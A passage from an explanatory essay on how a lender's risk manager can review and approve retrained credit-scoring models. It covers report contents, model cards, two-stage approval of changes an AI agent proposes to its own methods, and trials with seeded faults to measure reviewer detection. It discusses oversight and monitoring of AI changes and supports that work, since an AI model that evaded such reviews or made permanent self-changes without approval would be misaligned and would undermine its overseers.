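|---|---|---|
| Exact change and its trigger | Which data and settings should she check? | Judgement |
| Who or what proposed it | Whom can she question, and which claims need checking? | Judgement |
| Rejected alternatives, and how many | How far should she discount the winning score? | Experiments on software |
| Test gains and losses by subgroup | Does the change harm anyone? | Experiments on software |
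| Cases where the versions disagree | Which applicants should she look at? | Judgement, with related experiments on people |
| The explanation, its method and its known errors | Which input should she investigate? | Experiments on people, with little average benefit |
| A prediction that could prove the explanation wrong | Should she believe it? | Judgement, with related experiments on people |
| Untested risks | Should she order more tests or limit the change? | Judgement |
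| Rollback | What happens if she is wrong? | Experiments on software |
| The named approver and her reason | Who answers for the decision? | Judgement |

No experiment has tested the whole list on people who approve model changes. The explanation is the item that has been studied most in people, but it has the weakest case for a prominent position. Software developers also favoured tests over explanations when Rahman and colleagues asked what would be enough to approve a human-written change: 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour and 15.9% chose the author's explanation. For AI-written changes, 8.8% chose an explanation, though this drop was not statistically significant.

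The report should include a line about rejected alternatives, such as "the software tried 200 versions and kept this one". This would help the risk manager judge whether a small gain is luck more than another page of results would.

A signature can shift blame onto an approver who had no real chance to find a fault, so her entry should record what she received, how long she had and which tests she asked for. It should also name the person responsible for the data. The lender could test whether writing down a reason makes her more careful, using a design like the one in *Think Before You Accept* (2026). In that study, students accepted or rejected eight AI writing suggestions one at a time, and a random half had to write a short reason for each decision. The analysis compared 64 students who wrote reasons with 65 who did not.

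### Model cards and two-stage approval

Much of this list resembles a model card, the short document that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed for any newly released model. A card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its best feature is the breakdown of results by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many women as secretaries, all of them white, and many Black people in its factories. Because it hired many women and many Black people, the judges reasoned that it could not have discriminated against Black women. The lender could make the same mistake if it checked results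 for older applicants and for poor areas, but not for older applicants in poor areas.

A model card describes one model, usually for people deciding whether and how to use it. It covers differences from earlier versions only as part of one line in the first section, and it has no entry for rejected alternatives, rollback or an approver. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the format predates today's general-purpose AI and has no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments.

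Hatherley notes that developers often fail to revise such documents when they update a model. He suggests "update cards", which would list new test results and changes in the make-up of the training data and in the model's limits and biases. He doubts that anyone could keep them current for a system that changes every other day, or that users could learn from them why a particular output changed. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) is about how to get developers to write better cards, not whether cards improve a reader's decisions.

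A protocol from materials science changes the approval process itself. Córdova Carrizales, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic inverse design of spatially programmed materials*, built a language-model agent that designs recipes for implanting ions in materials. The agent can also propose changes to its own working methods. It must first consider four things:

- Evidence: a recurring problem, or one large and avoidable inefficiency with a clear cause.
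- Trade-offs: the effects on time, cost, quality and the user's effort.
- Feasibility: the exact change, what it depends on and what remains uncertain.
- Testability: what would count as success, and whether the agent can safely restore the old method.

A person then approves a limited trial. When the trial ends, the agent goes back to the old method and reports the results. The person then decides separately whether to adopt the change, drop it or ask for more data. Collecting more data requires a new plan and a new approval.

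The old method returns automatically, so a trial can't become permanent just because nobody stopped it. The lender could adapt this by having version B score applicants for a month while version A still makes the decisions. A faulty version B wouldn't harm any applicants during that month, and the risk manager would see which applicants would get a different decision. But a month is too short to learn who defaults, and she would have to give twice as many approvals. The four questions also leave out subgroups and cases where the versions disagree. Córdova Carrizales and colleagues describe their protocol but don't measure whether it improves anything.

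### A sample report for the lender

An invented report on version B could fit on one page:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Change and trigger | Scheduled monthly retraining. Version B has new weights but keeps the same five inputs and the 10% limit. |
| Proposer | The retraining program. A language model drafted this report, and an analyst checked the figures. |
| Alternatives | The program tried 12 settings. We tested the winner on loans that it had not used to choose between them. |
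| Gains and losses | Out of 100 recent defaulters, version A would decline 48 and version B 54. Out of 100 defaulters from before March, version A would decline 49 and version B 38. |
| Disagreements | The largest group consists of applicants from before March with two or more missed payments. Version A approves 22% of them and version B 61%. Ten examples follow. |
| Explanation | Postcode's attribution rises by 0.8, compared with at most 0.3 in harmless retrainings. Missed payments now count for almost nothing. We used Shapley values with fixed replacement values. They show which inputs the model uses, but not why their weights changed. |
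| Prediction | If postcode produced the gain on recent loans, retraining without it should remove most of that gain. If postcode also caused the loss on older loans, removing it should repair most of that loss. |
| Result | Without postcode, the model declines 47 of 100 recent defaulters, so the gain disappears. It declines only 36 of 100 older ones, so the loss remains. |
| Untested risks | Nobody has compared recent payment records with the credit bureau's originals. |
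| Rollback | We can restore version A within an hour. This would not reverse loans or refusals already issued. |
| Decision | Approve, reject, or unable to decide until: ____ Name, reason and time spent: ____ |

The test without postcode is useful because the lender wrote down in advance what would count against the explanation. Postcode accounts for the gain on recent loans, as the attribution difference suggests, and a reviewer who stopped there might approve version B. But removing postcode doesn't fix the poor results on older loans, so they must have another cause, and the line about missed payments suggests where to look for it.

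The lender should retrain the model without postcode, not just set every applicant's postcode to the average. Setting it to the average shows how much the finished model depends on postcode, but a retrained model can compensate by using related inputs, such as income. Retraining therefore shows whether the lender needs postcode to get the gain.

A helpful report is easy to write when the writer already knows the fault. The real lender would have this evidence only if it routinely tested every version on older loans. Even then, a sound model can also fail on those loans, so the report only gives the risk manager a reason to choose "unable to decide" and ask for the payment file.

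### A trial with seeded faults

To find out whether its reports work, the lender can give reviewers a mixture of sound changes and changes with seeded faults. Suppose it prepares 20 of each and has reviewers judge them with and without the explanation:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes rejected | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sound changes rejected | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
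| Correct decisions | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Cost if a missed fault counts 5 and a wrongful rejection 1 | 8 × 5 + 4 = 44 | 10 × 5 + 2 = 52 |

Accuracy is the same, but the cost is higher with explanations because reviewers miss two more faults.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. The theory behind this separates the ability to tell faulty changes from sound ones from a general willingness to reject:

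*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty changes rejected) − *z*(share of sound changes rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. In the invented trial, *d*′ is 1.09 without explanations and 1.28 with them, so the reviewers with explanations were slightly better at telling the changes apart. They were also more willing to approve. The lender might then keep the explanation to preserve that improvement but tighten its standard for approval, for example by requiring reviewers to check the payment file whenever an input's weight falls sharply.

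The cost also depends on how common faults are. Half the changes in the trial are faulty, so rejecting everything would cost only 20. Suppose instead that 10 of every 100 real proposals are faulty and reviewers keep the same rates. Without explanations, they would miss 4 faults and reject 18 sound changes, at a cost of 38. With explanations, they would miss 5 faults and reject 9 sound changes, at a lower cost of 34. With these rates and costs, explanations increase the cost only if more than one proposal in six is faulty. The lender should therefore recalculate the cost using its best estimate of the real share of faulty proposals, rather than rely on the trial's total.

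### Assigning reports and counting time

For each proposal, the lender prepares two reports that are identical except for the explanation and gives each reviewer one of them at random. No reviewer should judge the same proposal twice. If reviewers carry habits learned from reading explanations over to other proposals, it is better to give each reviewer the same kind of report throughout.

The lender may also want to know whether the content of a report matters or only its arrangement. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a way to test this. It assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, 20 to each, and each person made 12 decisions about approving actions proposed by an AI agent. Two of the interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed past events by time and the other organised them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions. Extra information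 therefore could not explain any difference between these two groups.

Forty reviews at an afternoon each would take one person every weekday afternoon for eight weeks, so the lender would have to shorten them. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* allowed up to ten minutes for each of four files of about 77 lines. Ten minutes would be unrealistic for reviewing a model, mainly because the reviewer would have no time to follow up a doubt. One compromise is to allow an hour per proposal and offer a list of tests that staff have already run, such as a comparison of old and new payment records. The reviewer can request any of these, and each request takes a few minutes from her hour. Both groups need the same time limit, because otherwise reviewers with explanations might catch more faults simply by looking for longer.

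### How many decisions are enough?

A trial with 20 faulty changes is too small to settle much. If reviewers reject 12 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the number of decisions about faulty changes that each group must make is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

If each reviewer judged ten faulty changes, that would take about 39 people per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. A lender with three risk managers can't run such a trial alone, though several lenders could pool their results. Twenty decisions per group are enough to detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 60% to 20%.

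Showing that a reviewer is dependable also takes many test cases. Wang and Qi calculate that a verifier must catch all of about 59 separate bad cases to show that it passes no more than 5% of such cases. The same calculation applies to a human reviewer. A small trial can still expose a bad process, because a reviewer who approves 15 of 20 seeded faults is clearly not a safeguard.

### When reviewers recognise the planted faults

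Airports have used seeded faults for years. Software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to images of real luggage, partly because real threats are so rare that security officers become less likely to report one. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who catch too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

The fakes do not always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images from one European airport. After adjusting for how they had selected the images, they found that 24% contained a visible error, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe. Screeners judged the placement implausible in 26%, such as a gun on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems, with a rate of 65%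 for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fakes, but they may have caught some by noticing that the image looked fake rather than by recognizing a weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since raters found two-thirds of the images realistic. The raters had also just spent an hour learning about errors in fake images, so they may have noticed more of them than they would at work.

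To plant a faulty change, the lender should corrupt a copy of the training records and run the normal retraining program, so that the test results, attributions and report are produced in the usual way. Changing version B's weights by hand could make it obvious that the fault was planted. Some of the sound changes should look just as strange, such as a large but justified increase in the model's reliance on postcode after a factory closure. Otherwise, reviewers could score well by rejecting anything unusual. After the trial, the lender can ask reviewers which proposals they thought were planted and analyse those separately.

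Wang and Qi recommend testing software verifiers on the same labelled cases every time, but human reviewers remember cases they have seen. The lender would therefore need new faults for each trial, and a technical block to keep any version with a planted fault out of use, even if a reviewer approves it. The lender would also learn only about the kinds of fault its staff thought to plant, and past incidents are the best source of other kinds. For example, once the lender has found the March file error, it can plant that error to test reviewers who have not heard about it.
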